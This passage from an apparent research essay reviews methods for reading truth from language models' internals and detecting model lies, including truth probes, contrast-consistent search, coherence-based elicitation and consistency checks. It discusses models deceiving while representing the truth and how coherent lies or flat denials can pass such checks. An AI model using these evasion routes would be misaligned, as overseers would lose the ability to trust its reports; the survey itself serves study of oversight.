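Early probes failed a much easier test, classifying negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probing method on LLaMA 30B. They fitted probes to statements on several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. A probe reading the last layer classified 82.6 per cent of statements about science correctly, but only 40.8 per cent of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the fitting data raised accuracy on negated statements only to 52.6 per cent.

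In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements with more varied structure. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on claims about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95 per cent of the claims about Spanish words.

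The models represented number comparisons differently depending on their size. In the smallest model, the comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the middle-sized model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, both kinds separated in the same direction.

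Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the models were only tracking how likely text was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about cities, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.63. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text scored below chance on datasets like this one, while the truth probes generally did much better.

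This rules out the simplest version of the second account, in which a model tracks only how probable the words are. It doesn't rule out the account as a whole, because people don't commonly assert that Paris is outside France either. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from common belief with the uncontroversial statements they used.

### Two directions for true and false

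Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the trouble with negation by using two directions instead of one. They approximate the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τg + τps

Here μ is the average for the statement's dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction g always points from false to true. The direction s points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

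So the gap between false and true is 2(g + s) for affirmative statements and 2(g − s) for negated ones. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements will point roughly along g + s. On negated statements, the gap in its scores is then proportional to

(g + s)·(g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

If g and s have the same length, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If s is longer, the probe ranks the false ones above the true ones. This could explain the 40.8 per cent, although Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model and non-linear probes.

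In Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model, g separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements. It also worked on German translations and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", neither of which the researchers had used to find it. They report a similar pair of directions in the base version of the model, which has had only pretraining.

One of their tests bears on the third account. They cast the chat model in roles such as an estate agent who knows that a house has termites but tells a buyer there are no bugs. If the direction tracked what the speaker would assert, this lie should have looked true. But a detector based on g classified 104 replies, all clearly lies or clearly honest, with 93.8 per cent accuracy. The evidence is limited. The prompt mentions the termites, so the detector could have been tracking whether the reply fitted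 the prompt. The researchers also left out the other half of the replies, which were ambiguous or didn't fit either category.

### Learning what kind of writer this is

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give evidence for the third account in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They suggest that models group writers with shared features into truthful and untruthful *personas*, then infer the persona from the text so far and continue in it.

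They tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions. A probe that read only the question could predict somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions also raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39 to 74 per cent, according to an automatic judge. A persona the model already had would explain this increase, but a habit of answering "no" would also help, because many TruthfulQA questions contain false assumptions. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, which could easily be chance.

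Joshi and colleagues trained small models on invented arithmetic so that they could control the training data. Each operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly picked one to be true. Some simulated writers mostly used the true interpretations, and others mostly used the false ones. The models applied a writer's habits to operators they had never seen that writer use. But the models did this reliably only when the training data contained writers who were truthful about every operator. When each writer was right about a different set of operators, the results showed no clear pattern.

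The models also represented both answers, not only the one the writer was about to give. For a writer who was nearly always wrong, one probe recovered the true answer 92.7 per cent of the time and another the false answer 96.4 per cent. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 47.8 and 24.6 per cent. However, the "true" interpretation was true only because the researchers had chosen it, and nothing in the equations made it different in kind from a widely shared error.

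### How a truth direction could arise

Ravfogel and colleagues built a small, single-layer model to show where a truth direction might come from. It reads sequences of four items, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Both capitals are correct in a true sequence and chosen at random in a false one. The model has to predict the last item, and the first pair is a clue to whether the second will be correct.

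Suppose 80 per cent of sequences are true and the model has memorised every capital. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do is give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.8 every time. If it checks the first pair, it can be almost certain of "Tokyo" after "France, Paris" and spread its bets after "France, Rome". With a very large number of possible answers, this lowers the average prediction penalty by

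−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.50

The saving is largest when half the sequences are true, and falls to about 0.06 when 99 per cent are.

The check works by cancellation:

1. When the network reads "France", it adds a signal for predicting "Paris" and subtracts the signal for "France" itself.
2. When it reads "Paris", it does the reverse, adding the signal for "France" and subtracting the prediction of "Paris".
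3. After a correct pair, these signals cancel. After "France, Rome", four are left over: a negative signal for France, a positive one for Italy, and predictions for and against Paris and Rome. If each has length 1, together they have length 2.
4. The network then *normalises* its activations, a standard step that divides them by their overall length. The leftovers make the total longer, so the division shrinks the signal for "Tokyo" and the model becomes less confident in what it has memorised.

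Normalisation also creates the truth direction. Some of the activations are the same in every sequence, such as the part that marks an item's position. Suppose this shared part has length 1, and everything else after a correct pair also has length 1. The total length is √2, so normalisation reduces the shared part to 0.71. After a false pair, there are also leftovers of length 2, so the total is √6 and the shared part shrinks to 0.41. A linear probe can use this difference to tell true pairs from false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, no linear probe can do so without normalisation.

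They also trained a less restricted one-layer network on 512 subjects, with 99 per cent of the training sequences true. It memorised the facts within the first 1,000 batches. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around when the network became less confident after false pairs. When every training sequence was true, the direction never appeared, presumably because there was nothing for it to predict. Small language models trained on English sentences went through the same two phases, but each learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work.

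Under this mechanism, the "correct" answer is the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data, whether or not it is true. If most text said that people use 10 per cent of their brains, the network would memorise that figure. It would then treat the pamphlet's 3 per cent as false, but also the neuroscientists' answer. The direction would track what people commonly assert, and the model would use it to infer what kind of writer it was reading. The second and third accounts would therefore both be partly right.

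A larger model might correct the myth by learning that writers who are reliable on other subjects reject it. The toy model can't show whether this happens. Ravfogel and colleagues present its mechanism as one possibility, which probably differs from the mechanism in real language models.

### Would a truth direction count as a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model works like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They say it's possible that no representation in a language model meets these standards. If none does, they think talking about the model's beliefs would be much less helpful.

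*Accuracy* means being right where the model ought to have true beliefs. The later probes are accurate on simple facts. The objection is that researchers can test accuracy only on settled claims, and the true ones nearly always share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or accepted by scientists. Researchers can't test the disputed claim "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", and the engineer can't test a flaw that nobody at the bank has found.

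A probe has *coherence* if its verdicts are logically consistent and stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. Bürger and colleagues' general direction is far better on this than the 2023 probes, but classifying sentences one at a time doesn't directly test whether the verdicts are consistent with each other. If a probe were right 94 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would still give a statement and its negation the same verdict about 11 per cent of the time. Even perfect coherence wouldn't be enough to show that a probe tracks truth, since "most Westerners believe this" is also a fairly coherent property.

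*Uniformity* means the same way of reading the representation works across subjects. The engineer needs this most, because it would let her fit a probe to known facts and use it to read the model's belief about an unknown flaw. The transfer from numbers to Spanish words is encouraging. However, Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements about cities were linearly separable even after they removed both truth directions. The remaining features didn't carry over to other topics, so a probe fitted to too narrow a dataset could rely on them.

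Another reason for caution is that activation probes did poorly on the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained. Those models had gone through a good deal of training after pretraining, so the results don't show what pretraining had taught them. But a probe for the bank would have to work on a model with a similar training history.

*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting the activations for false statements about Spanish words along a probe's direction, then having the model label the statements true or false. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they compared several directions:

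| How they found the direction | Effect on false statements |
|---|---|
| Difference between the averages for true and false statements about cities, including negated ones | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on the same statements | 0.33 |
| Difference between the averages for likely and unlikely text | 0.70 |

The first two directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so a probe can be accurate without finding what the model uses. In the third result, a direction for likely text changed the model's verdicts almost as much as a truth direction did, perhaps because truth and probability were closely correlated in these statements. A successful intervention therefore isn't enough to show that a direction represents truth.

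Under Herrmann and Levinstein's broader test, an intervention that makes a model represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false should also make it give worse advice to someone going out in the rain. A representation that affects advice in this way would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by a belief than one that affects only a true-or-false label.

### Knowing the truth and saying it

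Even a perfect truth direction wouldn't make a pretrained model honest. Pretraining rewards a model for ending the pamphlet's sentence with "3 per cent", even if the model represents that claim as false.

Ravfogel and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 3 8B. The correct ending of a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after true ones. Yet a linear classifier could separate true from false statements in the same model with more than 95 per cent accuracy. Shifting the activations towards the average for true statements tended to make the correct ending more likely again, even after false sentences. The model still had the fact available after false sentences but was less likely to state it.

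The engineer could try having the model continue the notes of an exceptionally careful code reviewer. This might well reveal flaws that such a reviewer would find. But even careful reviewers make mistakes, and a model that predicts their notes well will reproduce those mistakes. If no reviewer could find the flaw, the most likely continuation is that the code is safe. A pretrained model used this way has the same weakness as an evaluation simulator, although nobody has rewarded it for pleasing an evaluator.

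Developers could instead change the text a model is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of discussion of AI behaviour. The models behaved noticeably worse when the text included more synthetic documents about misaligned AI, and their misalignment scores fell from 45 to 9 per cent when it included more documents about well-behaved AI. So pretraining can affect how a model acts as well as what it represents.

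These scores measure misalignment, and a model could improve on them without becoming more honest. Still, documents can show the difference between honesty and telling people what they already think, which reviewers' feedback on checkable questions can't do even when it is correct. The author of a story decides what its AI knows, so the AI can report a flaw that no other character could find. Such stories would also have to show the AI volunteering relevant facts. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false.

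A model might learn from such stories how honest AI characters behave without applying the lesson to what it knows about the bank's code. It would also go through preference learning afterwards, with reviewers who can't see the flaw. Tice and colleagues found that post-training weakened but didn't remove the effects of the added documents.

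## Finding a truth direction without labels

The engineer's probe could track her own verdicts because she used them to fit it. Unsupervised methods don't use such verdicts. They search a model's activations for a direction with the properties expected of truth. Researchers hope this will avoid the requirement in P4 for cases where they already know what the model believes.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, *contrast-consistent search*. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes/no question.

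### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Write out each question twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Normalise the two sets separately. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word, so subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and likewise for "No".
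4. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
5. To answer a new question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, and see whether the result is above one half.

The fitting in step 4 uses no labels. It looks for the weights that minimise the average of this penalty, or *loss*, over all the pairs:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The confidence term on the right is the square of the smaller probability, so it is low only if the probe is confident that at least one version is false. Here is the loss for the question about cats under four different probes:

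| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With the consistency term alone, a probe could get a perfect score by outputting 0.5 for every statement. The confidence term penalizes that, but it isn't enough by itself, because a probe could satisfy it perfectly by classifying every statement as false.

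The top and bottom rows have the same loss, although one probe classifies "cats are mammals" as true and the other classifies it as false. The method therefore sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues tried both options and reported the more accurate one, which requires labels. They also proposed a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into opposite groups, one must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement. The group that contains the joined statement should then be the false one, provided that the model can evaluate such combinations.

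### What the original experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the same datasets. Across the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe fitted with labels. A probe fitted to one dataset often worked on another, which suggests that it relied on something more general than a quirk of one dataset.

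They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with absurd answers, such as that Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent.

This looks like a model saying one thing while representing another, but the effect may have come only from the prompt being unusual. Burns and colleagues found that correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect. They had no models known to lie and suggested lie detection as a test for later work.

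### Arbitrary features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Suppose a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and does the opposite for every other question. The two probabilities always sum to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero on every pair. The same construction works for any feature that divides the questions into two groups.

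They also proved that, for any probe, another with exactly the same loss gives whatever set of answers one likes. This second proof uses a corrected confidence term, because the original one favours low probabilities. (Answering 0.4 to everything costs 0.20, which is less than the cost of answering 0.5.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they could be linear or that fitting would find them. A linear probe can distinguish even from odd questions only if the "Yes" and "No" activations differ in one way for even questions and in the opposite way for odd ones. A model is unlikely to compute such a feature. The method's result therefore depends on which features the model represents most prominently.

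Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding features to the prompts. In one experiment, they ended each film review prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many runs of contrast-consistent search instead identified the inserted word perfectly. The runs differed only in their random starting weights.

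A more realistic version added a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever a text is about a company, but it didn't state her opinion on the final question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, but were fairly accurate on other topics. A probe fitted with labels did well in all the experiments, so the correct answers were still available in the activations.

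These results have limits. For a model with further training to follow instructions, a single mention of Alice's opinion was not enough to produce the effect, and the researchers had to repeat it several times. They also point out that a probe might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one in Alice's opinion, rather than represent her belief.

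### Is truth the most prominent consistent feature?

A defender of the method can accept the theorems and still argue that truth is the most prominent feature that passes the test in ordinary text, where no one has added "banana" at the end. Burns and colleagues had some evidence for this. Their method sometimes worked well with a single pair of statements. A simpler method, which finds the direction along which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, was right 70.1 per cent of the time. This simpler method uses no consistency condition, so if it finds truth, truth must account for much of the variation in those differences.

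The same result weakens the original argument for the method. If a search without the loss does almost as well, the loss may contribute little, and most of the method's performance may come from pairing the statements. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on individual answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

The beliefs of an evaluator are a harder case for this defence. A competent engineer who calls a piece of code flawed will deny that it is free of flaws, so her verdicts satisfy both terms of the loss. They also pass the test with "and", because she won't accept two statements that she thinks contradict each other. Adding more rules of logic won't help much, since a careful person's beliefs follow those too. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has replied that a model will have only a few features like this, so researchers could list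 them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many, because a model can predict internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Suppose a method finds only two directions in the bank example, one for "this code is flawed" and one for "the engineer will call this code flawed". Like the honest model and the evaluation simulator, they would differ only on snippets that fool the engineer, and on those she would think the direction for her own verdicts was the correct one.

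Searching for a prominent direction might also find one that tracks a human rater's verdict instead of the truth. If preference learning rewarded the model for answers the rater liked, her likely verdict would be among the most useful things for it to represent, although this is a conjecture.

### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a more direct test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. The errors followed rules that a person might plausibly use. With Bob in the prompt, for example, models were trained to judge whether a review was positive only by looking for words on a list of positive ones. The researchers made 96 of these *quirky models* from eight original models and 12 sets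 of questions.

The main experiment fitted probes to Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only easy cases but wants to know what a model believes in hard cases where its answers are wrong. A probe scores 0 per cent if it does no better than one fitted to Bob's answers, and 100 per cent if it does as well as one fitted to Alice's. On average, these limits correspond to AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87.

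| Method | Questions used for fitting | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe with labels | Alice's easy questions | 75% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% |

The bottom row shows the method used as its inventors intended, on questions nobody has labelled or selected, where it recovered very little. It did much better when the researchers restricted it to easy questions on which they could trust the model to answer truthfully. That restriction supplies information about the model's beliefs, even though the fitting uses no labels. The researchers also used correct labels to decide which group was true. Mallen and colleagues conclude that methods of this kind do not benefit directly from being unsupervised.

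One advantage of contrast-consistent probes was that they rarely switched to tracking the model's output, whereas probes fitted with labels sometimes did, especially in later layers. A contrast-consistent probe's score on Alice's easy questions was also a good predictor of its score on Bob's hard ones. A developer could therefore trust a good score more, although good scores were less common.

The experiment shows that a model can still represent the right answer while giving the wrong one. But the quirky models make rule-based errors when a name appears in the prompt, and there is no evidence that they are trying to hide the right answer.

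### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation*, has a pretrained model label a whole set of claims as true or false, then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It searches for labels that predict one another well and contain few contradictions. For a set of labels D, the score is

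U(D) = α · (sum over all claims of log P(label | claim, all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

The sum measures *mutual predictability*. To calculate it, the researchers hide each label in turn, show the model all the others as examples, and record how much probability the model gives to the hidden one. The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

One of their examples compares lying with honesty, and cheating on software tests with writing correct code. Each comparison has two opposing claims about which action is more harmless. The probabilities below are invented, and each applies to every label in its row.

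| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.7 | −1.43 |
| true, false, false, true | 0.5 | −2.77 |

None of the rows contains a contradiction, so the consistency rule can't distinguish between them. The bottom row scores badly because it ranks lying above honesty but correct code above cheating, and no single idea explains both. The middle row is coherent, but it reverses the meaning of "harmless". The model has learned what the word means, so it assigns the top row a higher probability. Unlike contrast-consistent search, the method can therefore determine which label means "true".

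Predictability alone isn't enough, because a set in which every label is "true" is also easy to predict. The contradiction count prevents this with simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same math problem can't both be correct.

Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and fix any contradictions.
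2. Pick another claim and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the current labels.
3. Fix any contradictions this causes, choosing the repair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls over time.
5. Repeat, sometimes returning to claims that already have labels.

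The temperature starts at 10, so the search initially accepts a drop of 5 points about 61 per cent of the time. When the temperature has fallen to 2, the search accepts the same drop 8 per cent of the time. Accepting worse scores early on helps the search escape from a bad start. When the researchers began with labels that were all wrong, performance fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with models trained on labels from outside, and with contrast-consistent search:

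| Task | Internal coherence | Outside labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The outside labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and the judgements of paid annotators for the third. The TruthfulQA result is the most relevant, because a model that labelled common opinion as true should have done badly. But the test doesn't separate truth from informed opinion, because informed people wrote the answer key.

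The method also worked on a task that people find hard, judging which of two blog posts a man wrote. It was right 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for human judges. In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The reward model was less accurate than one trained on 5,000 human labels.

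The method can bring out only ideas that are already natural to the model for the task. To show this, the researchers secretly decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The researchers add that people would still have to check that the model interprets an instruction as intended.

They present mutual predictability as an answer to the objection that many features are logically consistent. It excludes features such as the number of letters in a question, which a model would struggle to infer from examples. But an engineer's verdicts follow a pattern, and a model that has seen dozens of them could predict the next one well. If the prompt asks whether code is flawed, the literal meaning may steer the model towards the truth, but the score doesn't guarantee this. The pretrained model must also be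 able to recognise the flaw, which it might have learned to do only in later training.

### Follow-ups and stress tests from 2026

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that when nobody provides labels, the supervision comes from pretraining. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a model gives the first of two answers a probability of 0.5. If it then gives the second a probability of 0.9, the joint probability is 0.45. If the second clashes with the first and gets only 0.1, the joint probability is 0.05. Internal coherence maximisation optimises a close variant of this measure of coherence.

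Qiu and colleagues prove that, when some correct labels are available, preferring coherent answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy among a family of related methods. The guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the correct answers. They also offer a conjecture about when the same reasoning applies to training without any labels. The theory fits the successes on TruthfulQA and mathematics, where a model learns a lot of relevant information in pretraining. It gives less reason for confidence that the method would avoid errors found in most human writing.

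Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test sets make these methods look better than they are. They built harder test sets and tried contrast-consistent search, the simpler search for high variation, and a less compute-intensive relative of internal coherence maximisation in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels. They also tested probes fitted to easy labelled questions. No method was reliable on any of the three problems they introduced.

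One problem was that the methods could find a feature more prominent than truth. When given politicians' claims and a prompt asking whether each was factually correct, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead.

Another was imbalance. Almost all the code at a bank may be free of deliberate flaws, and in one of the tests 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples were safe. This could hurt contrast-consistent search by reducing how much truth varies among the "Yes, it is flawed" versions. If truth is coded as 1 and falsehood as −1, its variance among those versions is 1 when half the snippets are flawed, but only about 0.04 (4 × 0.01 × 0.99) when 1 per cent are. If none are flawed, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true, so subtracting the averages in step 3 removes the difference between true and false from the activations.

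The third problem was questions without a factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements and checked whether the methods gave confident answers on the mathematics and uncertain ones on the politics. An engineer would need a similar check, because a confident "no flaw" is misleading if the model has no basis for judging.

They also tried two remedies. One combined the predictions of several unsupervised probes, in case at least one tracked truth. The other added easy questions with labels to steer the search away from irrelevant features. Both helped in some cases, but neither solved the problems.

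### Choosing and validating a direction

Unsupervised methods remove most of the need for known beliefs when fitting a probe, but an engineer still needs some to choose among the results. Suppose a search gives her 16 candidate directions, each of which could point either way, making 32 possibilities. She could find the right one with five questions whose answers she knew, if each eliminated half of the remaining possibilities. Fitting a probe from scratch usually takes far more examples, so the saving could be large.

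But the candidates have to disagree on the five questions, and she has to know what the model believes about each. She could get some of these questions by having a colleague plant flaws that she then fails to notice. If the model works around the flaws, it presumably knows about them, and a direction that classifies the code as safe is probably tracking her verdict. As with the labels from the vault's operator, this can't rule out a direction that tracks a better-informed person's verdicts. To rule that out, she would need a flaw that the model knows about but nobody at the bank does.

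These methods therefore weaken P4 but don't refute it. Researchers can now fit a tool that reads a model's internals without using known cases, but they still need known cases to validate it, and those cases are hardest to get when the flaw is hidden.

An unvalidated direction could still help the engineer decide which code to review again. As Mallen and colleagues note, a method no more accurate than existing checks is useful if it makes different mistakes. If she misses 10 per cent of flaws and the probe independently misses 30 per cent, only 3 per cent escape both. If the probe has learned her verdicts, it misses every flaw she misses, and 10 per cent still escape.

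## Testing answers against one another

If the bank's model lies about the flaw, it has to keep its other answers consistent with the lie. An engineer who can't check the code can still check whether those answers contradict each other. Under P4, the model's reports are evidence only when the model is honest. But a contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, whether or not the model is honest.

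Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) developed ways to test a model's answers against one another in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Their aim was to find errors in models whose answers people can't grade directly. They suggest that the method might also expose lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth.

### Rules that connect answers

In a consistency check, a model answers questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way. For example, the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to one. If the model's answers break the rule, at least one is wrong, but the check can't show which.

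Fluri and colleagues first tried this on chess engines. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. They had the engine Leela Chess Zero evaluate 200,000 such positions on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), and its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent of cases. Leela plays better than any person, and there is no reason to suspect deception here, so a contradiction can come from error alone.

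They then tested two language models on forecasts. The table shows how often each model broke a rule by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | A world record never gets worse, for example | 42.0% | 16.0% |
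| Conditional forecasts | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The score for conditional forecasts is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 gives a score of 0.2. Suppose a model gives A a 30 per cent chance and B a 50 per cent chance, and gives each a 60 per cent chance if the other happens. The products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, which gives a score of about 0.35.

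Both models are now old, and newer ones may well do better. A more lasting concern is whether a model that passes one check will also pass others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its negation, large negation errors fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but large paraphrase errors rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent. They see this as slight evidence that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve others.

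### A guaranteed loss

Betting is a natural way to measure how badly a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance that the login code is flawed, a 70 per cent chance that the payments code is flawed, and a 20 per cent chance that both are. None of these looks odd alone, but if the first two are right, the chance that both are flawed must be at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1, or 30 per cent.

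A bettor who trusts the model accepts its probabilities as fair prices. He spends £60 on a ticket that pays £100 if the login code is flawed, and £70 on another that pays £100 if the payments code is flawed. He also sells, for £20, a ticket that pays £100 if both are flawed, so he has spent £110 net.

| What is flawed | He collects | He pays out | Result after the £110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | £200 | £100 | −£10 |
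| Login code only | £100 | £0 | −£10 |
| Payments code only | £100 | £0 | −£10 |
| Neither | £0 | £0 | −£110 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures inconsistency using *arbitrage*, the profit a trader can make whatever the outcome by exploiting prices that don't fit together. It also describes a forecaster that adjusts a model's probabilities to satisfy rules such as negation.

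Such adjustments needn't bring the probabilities closer to what the model believes. Raising the last figure from 20 to 30 per cent would end the guaranteed loss, but so would changing all three figures to 1, 1 and 0.01 per cent. Those figures would be a coherent lie if the model is nearly certain that the code is flawed. A set of answers passes every check of this kind as long as *some* possible set of beliefs would make all of them honest, whether or not the model holds those beliefs.

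### Questioning separate copies

Detectives question suspects in separate rooms so that the suspects can't adjust their stories to match. The engineer can do the same by copying a conversation and questioning each copy without showing it the others' answers. Suppose the model claims that a colleague approved the code, and the engineer asks ten copies what reason the colleague gave. If the claim is false and each copy invents one of five plausible reasons at random, all ten will agree only about once in two million attempts. If the approval was real and the model knows the reason, the copies can easily agree.

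Separating the copies stops them from communicating, but they still share a policy. If that policy is to give the most obvious reason, they will all give the same one, whereas human suspects have to agree on a story beforehand. A flat denial is even easier to keep consistent, because "there is no flaw" requires no invented details.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when reviewers share errors. If five reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, and adding more reviewers like them doesn't help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares polling independently trained models with sampling one model repeatedly, and its analysis predicts that the results depend mainly on how independent the errors are. Polling different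 models would help the engineer less if the models had all learned to reassure reviewers.

A short role-play instruction can be enough to make a model support the same false picture across many separate conversations, without seeing its earlier answers. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 false worldviews, with instructions as short as "You are a staunch flat-earther." They asked about 100 yes/no questions for each worldview, each in a separate conversation. Every answer in the final collection fitted the assigned worldview, but the researchers had discarded any question on which at least one model's answer didn't fit. The result therefore doesn't show how often models depart from an assigned worldview.

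### Unrelated follow-up questions

A lie might also affect a model's answers to unrelated questions. The 2023 detector in *How to catch an AI liar* looks for such effects by classifying the model's answers to 48 fixed yes/no questions. Some are about lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and others are factual, ambiguous or in an invented language. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, just after the suspected lie.

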